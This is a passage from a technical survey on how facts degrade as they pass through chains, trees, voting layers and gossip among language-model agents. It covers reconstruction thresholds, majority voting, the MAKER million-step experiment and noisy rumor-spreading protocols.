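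Little information also survives when the error rate is just below the critical rate. With a fan-out of 2 and an error rate of 13.6%, one percentage point below critical, the surviving information is roughly 0.08 to 0.14 of a bit, according to the bounds of Gu and colleagues.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* that the threshold stays exact when errors in the two directions have slightly different rates. λ is then 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

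However, a majority vote can then be wrong almost every time. With the unequal rates invented earlier for the chain, only 26% of the copies read "fixed" after 100 hops even if the deadline is fixed. The reader instead has to compare the share of copies that read "fixed" with the 20% that the relays' error rates would produce anyway, so it needs to know those rates.

Some correlations between errors are also harmless. *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (Gu, 2026) studies relays that send to groups, where either everyone in a group receives the relay's value or each receives a random one. For groups of two or three recipients, the threshold is the same as before, with b now the average total number of recipients per relay. Members of a failed group often receive different values in this model. If a failure instead gave them all the same wrong value,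 the group would provide no more information than one recipient.

### Merging the copies in stages

Merging a million messages in stages, with each agent reading a few and passing up its verdict, is more natural than giving them all to one agent, but it loses information. Mossel reports that with a fan-out of 3, taking the majority at each level works only below an error rate of 16.7%, whereas a single vote over all the copies works up to 21.1%. At 18%, local majorities in a deep tree do no better than chance, while a single vote is still right at least 64% of the time.

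The trouble is that a verdict of "fixed" looks the same whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Jain and colleagues proved that any method that passes up messages from a limited set of possibilities fails before the Kesten–Stigum threshold. The gap narrows as the set grows. They also showed that merging steps which are themselves noisy fail early, and a language model that summarizes other agents' answers is presumably such a step. So the agents in the middle should pass up the counts, and an ordinary program should do the adding. (A relay that votes before it sends its message on is a different case, since it can stop an error before the error spreads.)

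### Facts with more than two values

For a fact with q possible values, let λ again be the probability that a hop copies the value instead of drawing a fresh one at random. Counting the copies of each value works when bλ² > 1, whatever q is. It cannot work when bλ² < 1, as Mossel and Peres proved in *Information flow on trees*. For a yes/no fact, no other method does better than counting. Whether another method can do better for larger q depends on the number of values:

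- With three or four values, nothing beats the threshold if the fan-out is large enough. Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models*, proved this for three values on regular trees. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, extended it to four values and to trees with a random number of branches.
- With five or more values, such as the days of the working week, a reader can sometimes recover information that counting misses.
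- With very many values, such as the dates in a year, the condition approaches bλ > 1, which is much weaker.

The condition bλ > 1 comes from tracking only the unbroken copies of the source's date. Each agent that holds one passes it on intact to bλ others on average. If bλ is at most 1, the unbroken copies eventually die out, and every copy that remains is the result of some random draw. If bλ is above 1, they have a chance of continuing forever, which is 98.8% with a fan-out of 2 and an error rate of 10%.

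The reader still has to find the unaltered copies among the altered ones. Lee (2026), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, uses pairs of witnesses, which are copies that agree despite coming through different branches of the same relay. If two such copies both read "12 March", they almost certainly got the date from that relay, because two separate errors would hardly ever produce the same date out of hundreds. The reader can then infer what the relay held and work upwards from there. Counting how many copies give each date does not use this evidence, because it ignores which branch each copy came from.

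The highest error rates that each method can tolerate are:

| Fan-out | Yes/no fact | Very many values, by counting | Very many values, by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 29.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 42.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 34.2% | 68.4% | 90% |

The last column looks wonderful, but I would not expect language models to reach it, and the reason lies in the theorem's own assumptions.

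Lee's result requires errors to be scattered, so that any particular wrong value is rare. If 19 March is the natural mistake, relays on separate branches will make it independently, and the reader will take their agreement as confirmation. If every error swaps the correct date and 19 March, the limit for a fan-out of 2 returns to 14.6%, the same as for a yes/no fact.

For facts with only a few possible values, the advantage over counting is also fragile. Mossel reports that enough extra noise on the final copies moves the threshold back to bλ² = 1.

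Losses are much easier to survive than alterations. If each hop either passes the fact on intact or visibly drops it, the reader needs only one surviving copy, and the same argument about unbroken copies applies. With a loss rate of ℓ per hop, the fact can survive many hops if b(1−ℓ) > 1. A fan-out of 2 can therefore tolerate losses at almost half of all hops, but it can tolerate alterations of a yes/no fact at fewer than 15%.

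### Messages that spread without a plan

Information often spreads with no fixed fan-out. For example, each new agent on a project might ask a randomly chosen agent that already knows the deadline, and later pass it on to others. The connections between the agents then form a random recursive tree. *Broadcasting on Random Recursive Trees* (Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, 2020) studies what a reader can recover from every agent's copy and the connections between agents, without knowing which agent was the source.

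Let D(n) be the number of right copies minus the number of wrong ones among the first n agents. The next agent picks an informant at random, whose average score is D(n)/n, and the hop multiplies this by 1−2ε. On average, therefore,

D(n+1) = D(n)·(1 + (1−2ε)/n)

*Broadcasting on Random Trees* (Kardas, Shneer and Wachtel, 2026) bases its analysis on a more general version of this recursion. Multiplying the factors shows that D(n) grows roughly as n^(1−2ε). The excess of right over wrong copies, as a share of all n agents, shrinks roughly as n^(−2ε), with a constant factor between 1 and 1.13.

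Accuracy decays slowly. Among a million agents, about 88% hold the right answer at an error rate of 1%, and about 63% at 5%. The tree branches so much that the average copy has made only about 13 hops. If the million agents had formed a single line, nearly all of them would have had to guess.

Even more agents end up right if they prefer popular informants, because more of them are then close to the source. Suppose the error rate is 5% and an agent's chance of being asked is proportional to one plus the number of agents it has already told. By the formulas of Kardas and colleagues, about 74% of a million agents would then be right, instead of 63%.

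A majority vote over all the agents again depends on whether the average excess outgrows the random variation. The average excess grows as n^(1−2ε) and the variation grows at least as fast as √n, so the excess can outgrow the variation only if ε is below 1/4. Addario-Berry and colleagues proved that the vote beats guessing when ε is below 1/4 and is no better than a coin toss in the long run when ε is between 1/4 and 1/2.

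Kardas and colleagues showed that in a large tree with error rate ε, the vote is wrong with probability at most 8ε. This bound is useful only for error rates below 6.25%, because above that it exceeds one half. Their sharper formula gives at most 4.1% at an error rate of 1% and at most 24% at 5%, while a single agent picked at random is wrong about 12% and 37% of the time, respectively.

### Why a million copies are not a million witnesses

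The copies in a tree share their early hops, so their majority is less reliable than that of equally accurate independent witnesses. If a million independent witnesses were each right 63% of the time, their majority would almost always be right.

Suppose the first hop changes the deadline from "fixed" to "flexible". Every later agent gets its information from the source, the first recipient, or one of their descendants. On average, the source's side and the first recipient's side each end up with half of the tree, so one mistake may lead half a million agents to agree on the wrong answer. The split varies a lot because a side that is ahead early attracts more newcomers. In one run out of ten, the altered side has more than 90% of the agents.

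A reader who doesn't know which agent came first will be wrong at least ε/2 of the time with any method, even with unlimited copies. At an error rate of 5%, that is one time in 40. Addario-Berry and colleagues note that the source and the first recipient are statistically indistinguishable without their labels, so after an error at the first hop, the reader can only guess at random.

A reader can get close to this limit by looking at the shape of the tree. Addario-Berry and colleagues use the copy at the centroid, the agent whose removal makes the largest remaining piece of the tree as small as possible. The centroid tends to be near the source, and its copy is wrong with probability at most ε. At an error rate of 5%, that single copy has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, while the guarantee for a vote over all million copies is only 24%. A system that logs who told whom can use this method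 or, better still, find the original message, but a system that keeps only the answers has to rely on the vote.

In the model, each agent hears the fact once and never updates it. The model therefore doesn't fit gossip protocols, where agents hear the fact repeatedly, or the many real cases in which a correction follows the rumor.

### Fan-out that divides the work

Most fan-out in language model systems instead divides the work. A lead agent splits a research question into parts, gives each part to a different subagent, and combines their reports. If one subagent drops a finding, no other branch has a copy of it. A system may use both kinds of fan-out, for example when the planner gives every writer the deadline but only one of them the penalty clause.

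He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models how many findings get from the bottom of such a tree to the top. An agent that receives b items keeps each one with probability C·b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ measures how much crowding hurts. With N findings and k levels of summarizing, each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, so the expected number of findings kept is

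N·(C·b^(−δ))^k = C^k·N^(1−δ)

The number of levels affects only the factor C^k. Splitting the work gives each agent less to read, but the findings must pass through more summaries. The effects of crowding cancel exactly, leaving a loss at every level. He estimates C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34, so of 100 findings, a single agent would keep about 12 and a lead agent with ten subagents about 7. He also estimates that one brief in sixteen sends a subagent off target, which lowers the team's figure to about 6.

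The estimates come from 600 production traces of a research agent. To estimate δ, He checked whether the agent ever used each of 98,768 web addresses its searches returned, and how full the context was when each one arrived. For C, he looked at the turn the agent wrote immediately after a search, and counted a result as kept if that turn contained its address or the distinctive words of its title. When a search returned a single result, the agent kept it 57.1% of the time.

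C measures whether the agent mentions an item in its next turn, not whether the item stays true. If an agent mentions a contract but gets its deadline wrong, the item still counts as kept. A useless search result that the agent rightly ignores counts as lost, as He acknowledges. A lead agent probably ignores fewer of its own subagents' reports than of its search results, so 0.571 is probably too pessimistic for a real hierarchy.

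Combining the two constants is also a problem. Crowding hardly mattered in the turn right after a search, when the agent mentioned about a third of the results whether there were 5 or 41 of them. The stronger effect appeared only over the whole session. He takes this as evidence that one power law does not describe the entire curve.

The conclusion that extra levels never help depends on the shape of the curve. If an agent can summarize ten items without loss but not a hundred, two levels with a fan-out of ten will keep everything, while a single agent will not. Zeng's strong relay, which kept all twelve facts in a brief for six hops, suggests that a range where summarizing is lossless exists when the instruction is to keep everything. For this case, He recommends the widest fan-out at which summarizing stays nearly lossless.

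Dividing the work has other benefits in He's model. The lead agent reads fewer items, so fewer errors can enter the one context that lasts for the whole task. Two levels of agents also deliver more findings than one for the same money once a task has more than about 403 findings. Few tasks are that large. In 7,244 production sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8% started a subagent. Three-quarters of those sessions started just one, which leaves a reader with no second copy to compare.

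## Redundancy and voting among independent copies

An intake agent that can send several copies of its brief could start several separate chains of relays and have the scheduler take a vote among the final reports. Or the relays could compare copies along the way, each reading several messages and passing on the majority version. Both designs rely on redundancy, meaning that several copies of the same fact reach a reader by different routes or from different attempts. If the relays are honest and make their errors independently, both designs can carry a fact through many relays, but on a long chain, voting only at the end takes thousands of times as many resources.

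### One vote at the end

Take the question of whether the deadline is fixed, and let N separate chains carry the answer over T hops. Score each report +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. By the formula for a single chain, one report scores (1−2ε)^T on average, so the N reports together score N(1−2ε)^T. This total also varies by about √N from one run to the next. The vote becomes useful once the average exceeds the variation, which takes about

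N = 1/(1−2ε)^(2T)

chains. At an error rate of 5%, that is about 8 chains for 10 hops, 68 for 20 and 38,000 for 50. Even then the majority is right only about 85% of the time, and getting to 99% takes roughly five times as many chains.

A cleverer rule than voting would not help much, because the copies jointly hold too little information. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) restates a bound by Evans and Schulman that is the counterpart, for any network, of the limit for trees. Under this bound, the copies together hold at most (1−2ε)^(2T) bits for each route of T hops from the source. With far fewer chains than the formula requires, the total is at most a small fraction of a bit.

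Protecting a date takes far fewer copies, as long as wrong dates scatter over the whole year. At the same error rate, a chain of 50 hops delivers the source's date intact 7.7% of the time. Among a hundred chains, about eight give the right date, while any particular wrong date seldom turns up more than three times. The most common date is right more than nine times in ten. This advantage disappears if the errors concentrate on a single wrong date, such as 19 March.

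Agents that collect the reports in stages should pass on vote counts instead of verdicts, as with the copies in a tree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) has nine workers and three leads. If each lead reports only its own group's majority, four votes can beat five, as when the groups split 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3. If each worker is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the final verdict is wrong 9.9% of the time when the leads pass on counts and 12.0% when they pass on majorities.

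### A vote at every hop

Now arrange the relays in layers. Each relay reads messages from three relays in the layer before, chosen at random, and adopts the majority. Its fan-in is three. Let x be the share of relays in one layer that hold the wrong answer. A message from that layer arrives wrong with probability

p = ε + (1−2ε)·x

The next relay goes wrong if at least two of its three messages are wrong, so the share of wrong relays in the next layer is

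x′ = 3p² − 2p³

At an error rate of 5%, this share is 0.7% after the first hop and 0.9% after the second. It then settles at 1.0% and stays there at any depth, because the votes remove errors as fast as the hops add them. Makur and colleagues give the level at which it settles:

x = ½·(1 − √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε)³))

When ε is above 1/6, the expression under the root is negative and the stable level disappears. To see why, suppose the right answer has only a slight lead in some layer. The noise of the hop multiplies the lead by 1−2ε, and the majority of three multiplies it by 3/2. The lead grows if 3(1−2ε)/2 is above 1, that is, if ε is below 1/6. At higher error rates the lead shrinks at every hop, and the layers drift towards an even split whatever the contract said.

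| Error rate per hop | Wrong relays in a layer, at any depth | Separate chains needed for 50 hops |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 8 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 38,000 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.9 billion |
| 15% | 23% | 3 million billion |
| 20% | rises to 50% | more still |

The critical rate generally rises as each relay reads more messages. It is 16.7% with either three messages or four, if ties are broken at random. It rises to 23.3% with five messages and 29.7% with nine, and approaches 50% as the number grows. With only two messages, there is no majority when they disagree, so Makur and colleagues alternate two rules instead. Relays in even layers answer "fixed" only if both messages say "fixed", and relays in odd layers answer "fixed" if either does. This works up to an error rate of 8.9%.

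### How wide the layers must be

The recursion describes very wide layers, where the share of wrong relays hardly varies by chance. In a narrow layer, enough relays can err by chance to make the majority wrong, and later relays will then preserve the wrong answer as reliably as they preserved the right one.

With three relays per layer, each reading all three in the previous layer, the majority flips about once in 1,300 hops at an error rate of 5%. After 50 hops, the majority of the last layer is right about 95% of the time, and the network has used 150 relays, compared with 1.9 million for the 38,000 separate chains. With five relays per layer, each reading all five, the majority flips about once in 1.6 million hops.

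These figures assume that each error affects a single reader, as when one relay misreads a message that the others read correctly. Language models also make mistakes while writing, and then every reader gets the same wrong text. If all errors are of this kind, three relays per layer are right only 74% of the time after 50 hops. Using seven per layer, or 350 relays in total, brings the figure back to 99%.

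With random connections and a fixed fan-in, the layers have to widen with depth. Makur and colleagues proved that, below the critical error rate, it is enough for the number of relays in layer k to be a sufficiently large multiple of log k. A majority vote over the last layer then stays better than a coin toss at any depth. A tree without voting needs exponentially many relays to achieve this.

Layers must widen somewhat as the chain gets longer if the fact is to survive. In Mossel's model, each hop either copies a yes/no fact or, with probability 2ε, replaces it with a coin toss, which gives an error rate of ε. A layer of L relays that each read d messages receives dL messages, and all of them are random with probability (2ε)^(dL). If that happens even once, no later layer carries any information about the source. In an endless chain with layers of constant width, it is certain to happen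 eventually. Makur and colleagues show that the fact is lost, whatever rules the relays follow, if the width at hop k stays below log(k)/(d·log(1/(2ε))). This minimum is tiny at practical depths. With d = 3 and an error rate of 5%, it is two relays after a million hops.

The impossibility result for high error rates has its own conditions. For a fan-in of three, they are:

- the error rate is above 1/6
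- every relay takes a majority of messages from randomly chosen relays
- the width grows more slowly than (2/(3(1−2ε)))^k, which at an error rate of 20% means by less than about 11% per hop

Under these conditions, in almost every network, even a reader who sees the whole last layer and knows all the connections ends up guessing. The limit on width is necessary because exponentially wide layers could preserve the fact without voting, as a tree does.

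This does not quite prove that majority voting is the relays' best rule. Above 21.1%, no rule works with a fan-in of three unless the width grows exponentially. Between 16.7% and 21.1%, Makur and colleagues exclude other rules only for a reader who sees a single relay in the last layer. They conjecture that a reader who sees the whole layer would also fail if the width grows no faster than the logarithm of the depth.

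Whether the fact survives depends on how the relays are connected as well as on the network's width. An earlier version of the work, *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018), considers a regular two-dimensional grid in which each relay reads only two neighbours. If every relay answers "fixed" only when both neighbours do, the fact is lost at any positive error rate, even though the grid widens and has room for more copies. The random connections in the other networks mix the copies, so a cluster of wrong relays does not keep passing its errors to the same relays.

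### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The recursion goes back to John von Neumann, who studied in 1956 how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His components took the majority of three inputs and then gave the wrong output with probability ε. He derived the critical rate of 1/6 heuristically, using a fixed-point argument like the one above. As Makur and colleagues recount, he could prove only that reliable computation is possible when ε is below 0.73%. Hajek and Weller later proved that 1/6 is a limit for circuits in which each component feeds only one other, even if the components use rules other than majority.

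Von Neumann started with many perfect copies of the input and let the components fail. Makur and colleagues start with one source, let the messages fail and assume that the votes are exact. The critical rate is the same in both models, but at an error rate of 5%, 1.0% of the relays in the layered network hold the wrong answer, compared with 5.9% of the outputs in von Neumann's circuit. The circuit's share is higher because an error made during a vote isn't corrected until the next one.

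A language model that reads three messages and writes the verdict in its own words can fail, like von Neumann's component, because it can count the votes correctly and still write the wrong date. This is another reason to let an ordinary program count the votes and copy the winner.

### Sending the same message again

A sender can also provide extra copies by repeating its message over the same link, and the receiver can take a majority of what arrives. If the link alters each transmission independently, this is as good as hearing from several senders.

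The drawback is delay. If every relay on a chain of m hops waits for the same number of repetitions, that number has to grow with log m, since each relay is another place where the vote can fail. The total time then grows as m·log m.

Ling and Scarlett found a simple protocol in which the time grows only in proportion to m. Most relays forward each answer as soon as it arrives. Every fourth relay waits for three answers, takes the majority and sends it three times. Every sixteenth relay waits for nine, every sixty-fourth for 27, and so on. These relays take majorities of three in stages and send the result once for each answer they waited for.

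The proof that errors do not build up has two steps. Suppose that a block of answers goes wrong with probability e between one relay and the next at the same level.

1. Between two relays of the next level up there are four such stretches, so a block goes wrong with probability at most 4e.
2. The relay at the end compares three blocks and errs only if at least two are wrong, which has probability at most 3·(4e)² = 48e².

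If e is at most 1/48, then 48e² is also at most 1/48, so the bound holds at every level. The final answer is wrong at most one time in twelve, however long the chain is. Total waiting stays low because few relays wait for many answers. At level l, at most m/4^l relays each wait for 3^l answers, so the total over all levels is at most 4m. If the error rate is between 1/48 and 50%, repeating each hop a fixed number of times first brings the effective rate below 1/48. With small changes, the protocol also makes the final error shrink towards zero as the chain gets longer.

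Ling and Scarlett show that a yes/no fact cannot reliably cross more than (1−2ε)² hops per time step, where ε is the error rate at each hop. At a 5% error rate, the limit is 0.81 hops per time step. *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that the exact maximum speed over links that can alter messages is unknown, even for a single yes/no fact. If links lose messages but never alter them, the maximum speed is 1 minus the loss rate. Each relay keeps sending the last answer it received, and relays don't need to vote because any answer that arrives is true. A chain with 5% losses therefore takes about 53 time steps to deliver a fact over 50 hops.

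Repetition can also be combined with several routes. Ling and Scarlett (2023), in *Maxflow-Based Bounds for Low-Rate Information Propagation over Noisy Networks*, consider a fixed network in which the relays may use elaborate codes. For a yes/no fact, the chance of error falls exponentially with time, at a rate equal to the maximum flow through the network, as if the links were pipes. Two separate routes of the same quality therefore double the rate, while a single route is only as good as its worst link. If the only route has one weak relay, adding a second route around it would help more than improving the other relays.

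### When a model repeats its own mistake

A noisy wire makes a new random error each time, but a language model may repeat the same one. If the planner sends the same task list three times, all three copies have the same wrong date, so repetition protects only against losses in transit. To produce a new attempt, the planner has to write the task list again from the message it received, with some randomness in its word choice.

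Independent attempts at a problem often repeat the same mistake. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) drew 24 independent answers to each problem in a coding benchmark. In one set of runs, 61.8% of wrong answers matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, and in another, 40.5% did. Voting can still work if the right answer is more common than any repeated wrong one. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) documents cases where voting fails because all 15 answers randomly sampled from a model have the same wrong meaning.

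Agreement among copies is weaker evidence than it looks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test of GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. When more than 80% of the model's samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time. Copying a deadline is much easier than answering such questions, so a relay's errors probably recur less often across copies, but it isn't safe to assume they are independent.

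Suppose that a relay is wrong 5% of the time, and that one percentage point of this comes from sentences it misreads at every attempt. Repetition can remove at most the other four points. For a sentence that a relay misreads 60% of the time, always in the same way, more voting increases the error rate, to 65% with a majority of three attempts and 73% with a majority of nine.

### A million steps without an error

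The most impressive demonstration of voting at every hop is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to know whether language models could execute a very long task without a mistake.

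Each call to the model (GPT-4.1 mini) produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that determines every move, the previous move and the current position of all disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. The run is a chain of more than a million hops, and the only history each call receives is the previous move and the current position.

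At every step, MAKER draws answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If one vote is wrong with probability ε, the wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−ε)/ε)^k)

which is close to ε^k when ε is small. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of one vote would lead to about a thousand wrong moves over the whole task. A lead of two would lead to about one, and a lead of three to about one in every thousand runs. Each further vote in the required lead permits a task about a thousand times as long. This is why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total cost with s·log s. The width of the layers in Makur and colleagues' networks grows logarithmically for the same reason: the more hops there are, the rarer a failed vote has to be, and extra votes make failures exponentially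 rarer.

Voting only at the end would not have worked, because there would have been practically no correct solutions to vote for. At the same error rate, an attempt at 1,000 moves is free of errors 37% of the time, but an attempt at all million moves practically never is. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves between votes.

MAKER used k = 3, a value chosen after measuring the model's error rate on a sample of moves, and the full run made no mistakes. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes at each step. MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. This filter mainly helped by reducing the number of steps whose first two votes were both wrong. There were many more such steps than the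 one or two that independent errors would produce.

One step needed 18 votes. The model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and placed disk 13 on it. Some of these answers put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end. Because MAKER compares answers exactly, it counted them as different candidates, which split the votes for the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples, the right answer's lead kept growing.

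### Why the puzzle suited voting

The task had several properties that most messages between agents lack. Each step was small enough for a cheap model to get right almost every time. Each step also had only one right answer, so a program could compare votes character by character. The difficulty hardly varied from step to step, and Meyerson and colleagues knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

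MAKER's message also contained everything the next agent needed. As Anchan and Sen (2026) note in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, MAKER passes the state of the task from step to step, which here is the complete position of the disks. This prevented losses at the handoff. In a run of a million steps, such a loss does as much harm as a failed vote, so both must be about as rare as one in a million. A summary that dropped one disk in every thousand steps would have ruined the run, no matter how reliable the votes were.

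Results on a different puzzle show how much it mattered that the steps were equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied single-step calls and the same voting rule, again with a lead of three, to Checkers Jumping, where two groups of pieces swap places along a line, but left out MAKER's filter for suspicious answers. The model o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% of those with 12, which take 168. If every move were equally hard, it should have solved about 72% of the longer puzzles.

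The difference came from a few hard moves that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. Extra votes on those moves only reinforce the wrong answer, and no later agent can undo it because each agent sees only the latest position. Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56% by making the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagreed, and by combining these plans with ones that started from earlier positions. This method still misses mistakes on which the first votes all agree.

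Before choosing how many votes to take, the designer of a relay chain therefore needs to know whether the relay gets any facts wrong most of the time. The average error rate does not show this, and a sample large enough to estimate the average can easily miss those facts.

### Comparing messages in free text

Three writers who agree about the contract might describe the deadline as "by Thursday 12 March", "no later than 12/3/2026" and "the second Thursday in March". A program that compares text exactly would count these as three different answers, so the system has to reduce the messages to claims a program can compare before it takes a vote.

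Voting on each fact separately would be more reliable than voting on whole messages, even if wording didn't vary. Suppose each message contains twelve facts, each independently right 90% of the time. Only 28% of messages are right in every detail, and there is a 19% chance that at least two out of three messages are entirely right. With a separate vote on each fact across the three messages, each fact is right 97.2% of the time, and all twelve are right 71% of the time. MAKER benefits from the same effect by voting on single moves.

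The simplest way to get comparable claims is to have each writer fill in fields such as "delivery date", "fixed or flexible" and "who can grant an extension". A program can then convert the dates to one format and count matching answers. The fields must include the distinctions that matter. A field for the date alone would give a unanimous 12 March even if two of the writers had turned a requirement into a suggestion. An empty field should count as an abstention, because a writer who omitted the deadline has not reported that there is none.

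When the messages are already written as prose, a language model has to extract the claims or judge which messages mean the same thing. *Too Consistent to Detect* groups answers by meaning in this way, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model for the comparison when exact matching is impossible. A model that is too strict splits the votes for the right answer, while one that is too lenient treats 12 March and 19 March as the same deadline. Extraction also adds a hop with its own error rate. If one model extracts the claims from all three messages, it can make the same mistake three times, and voting will not detect it.

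Another approach is to turn free text into a multiple-choice question. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had some agents propose ways to split up the problem and others vote for one of the numbered proposals. The proposals no longer need to match, because the voters choose between them instead of writing their own. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six digits. For the contract, several writers would draft the cover note, and several readers would pick the draft that best fits the planner's task list. The winner can be no better than the best draft, however, so voting can't correct an error that appears in every draft.

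Voting on each fact separately has the opposite weakness, because it can produce a message that nobody wrote. The date might come from two writers who read the contract correctly and the weekday from two who did not, giving "Friday 12 March". Facts that depend on one another therefore need a check after the vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) builds a theory on such checks. The theory divides a task into yes/no subclaims, and verifiers test whether small groups of them fit together. One successful test can settle several subclaims at once, and a subclaim that an agent failed to deliver can sometimes be inferred from the others. But the theory covers only missing verdicts and assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct, so it does not address the wrong date stated with confidence.

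Counting also ignores the reasons the messages give. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) groups agents' reasoning with the same meaning into branches and finds the points where the branches diverge. At each point, an auditing model picks the branch it judges most reliable, based on how many agents support each branch, what they agreed on before it and the evidence for the next steps. A lone writer who quotes the clause containing the date could then prevail over two who only state a date. The auditor can be wrong too, and a convincing quotation may be invented, so this works best where a program can look up the clause.

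## Rumor spreading with noise and when a relay should wait

Voting at every hop works when the relays are arranged in layers. Agents that contact one another at random have no layers, and only one of them knows the fact at the start, so a vote among the others would be worthless. Whether they can all still learn the fact depends largely on what an agent does while it has nothing to report.

### Push and pull

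Computer scientists call this kind of random contact gossip. In each round of push gossip, any agent that wants to send a message sends it to another agent chosen at random. In pull gossip, each agent reads the current answer of another agent chosen at random. Clementi, Natale and colleagues (2018) point out in *Consensus Needs Broadcast in Noiseless Models but can be Exponentially Easier* that an agent can decline to send in push gossip but has to answer in pull gossip.

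Without errors, this hardly matters, because both forms inform everyone within a constant multiple of log n rounds, where n is the number of agents. In push gossip, each informed agent can inform at most one other per round, so the number of informed agents at most doubles, and a million agents need at least 20 rounds.

### Why agents should stay silent at first

*Breathe before Speaking* (Feinerman, Haeupler and Korman, 2013) studies push gossip with errors. One of n agents knows whether the deadline is fixed. Each message is a single anonymous yes or no, and each hop flips it with probability ε, which may be close to 50%.

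Two obvious strategies fail. The first is for each agent to stay silent until it has two messages to compare. This leaves only the source sending at first, and with a million agents it takes over a thousand rounds on average for the source to pick the same agent twice.

Alternatively, every agent could forward its first message immediately. The number of copies then doubles in each round, and half of them have just made another hop. At an error rate of 40%, a hop cuts the average score (+1 for a right copy, −1 for a wrong one) to a fifth, so the average over old and new copies falls to 60% of its previous value each round. The chance variation in that average falls only to about 71%. After enough rounds, the surplus of right copies is too small to distinguish from chance variation. At lower error rates the surplus can survive on average, but one early error may still mislead most of the agents,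 as in the random trees described earlier.

Feinerman and colleagues' protocol avoids both problems:

1. Only the source sends, for a number of rounds of order log n/(1−2ε)². The agents it reaches stay silent until this phase ends, and each then adopts one of the messages it received as its opinion.
2. These agents now send their opinions in every round of a new phase, while the agents they reach stay silent and listen. When the phase ends, each newcomer adopts one of its messages at random and joins the senders. More phases follow until everyone has an opinion.
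3. All agents send their opinions in every round. At the end of each phase, an agent that has collected enough messages switches to the majority among them. This happens a number of times of order log n.
4. Everyone collects one last, larger batch and adopts its majority.

The silence in the first two steps lets each hop reach more agents. If a phase lasts 99 rounds, the number of informed agents grows about a hundredfold while the message makes only one more hop. At an error rate of 40%, the average score again falls to about a fifth, but the chance variation falls to a tenth, so the surplus stands out more clearly. Waiting also lets all branches grow at the same pace, so no early recipient dominates. Each agent still can't be sure of its answer, since it adopts a single message that is right little more than half the time.

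At the end of the second step, the share of agents that are right exceeds one half by at least order √(log n/n), which is about 0.4 percentage points for a million agents. Repeated majority votes then amplify this lead. Suppose 50.4% of the agents are right and each takes a majority of 201 messages, still with an error rate of 40%. After the first vote, 50.9% are right. The next four votes raise the share to 52%, 55%, 60% and 72%, and after eight votes it is 99.8%.

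The process takes on the order of log n/(1−2ε)² rounds and n times as many messages. No protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because each agent would need about log n/(1−2ε)² messages to be sure even if they all came directly from the source. The process works at any error rate below 50% because agents read more messages when the error rate is higher. Networks that take majorities of three fail above 16.7%.

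However, the constants in the proof are so large that each vote in the third step uses more than 33 million messages per agent. Feinerman and colleagues say they did not try to reduce this number, and the calculation with 201 messages suggests that far fewer are enough. The protocol also assumes a shared clock, and working without one adds on the order of log² n rounds.

### When a vote makes the error worse

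*Noisy Rumor Spreading and Plurality Consensus* (Fraigniaud and Natale, 2015) extends the protocol to facts with any fixed number of possible values. Agents now adopt the most common value in each batch. The time is again of order log n divided by the square of a number that measures how much of a lead survives one hop.

The extension needs a condition on the errors. Whenever the right value leads every other value by a certain margin among the agents' opinions, it must also lead among the messages that arrive. Errors that scatter evenly over all wrong values satisfy this condition.

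Majority voting may fail when errors are lopsided. Suppose that one in ten "fixed" messages arrives as "flexible" and none changes the other way. If 51% of the agents hold "fixed", only 46% of the messages they receive will say "fixed". A majority vote then amplifies the wrong answer, and larger batches make this more certain. The softened requirements in Sun and colleagues' handoffs were errors of this kind.

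### Pull gossip and the value of silence

Boczkowski, Feinerman and colleagues (2017), in *Limits for Rumor Spreading in stochastic populations*, prove that pull gossip with errors is drastically slower. In their model, a reader may mistake any message for any other. For a yes/no fact with s sources, the number of rounds must be at least of order

n·ε / (s²·(1−2ε)²)

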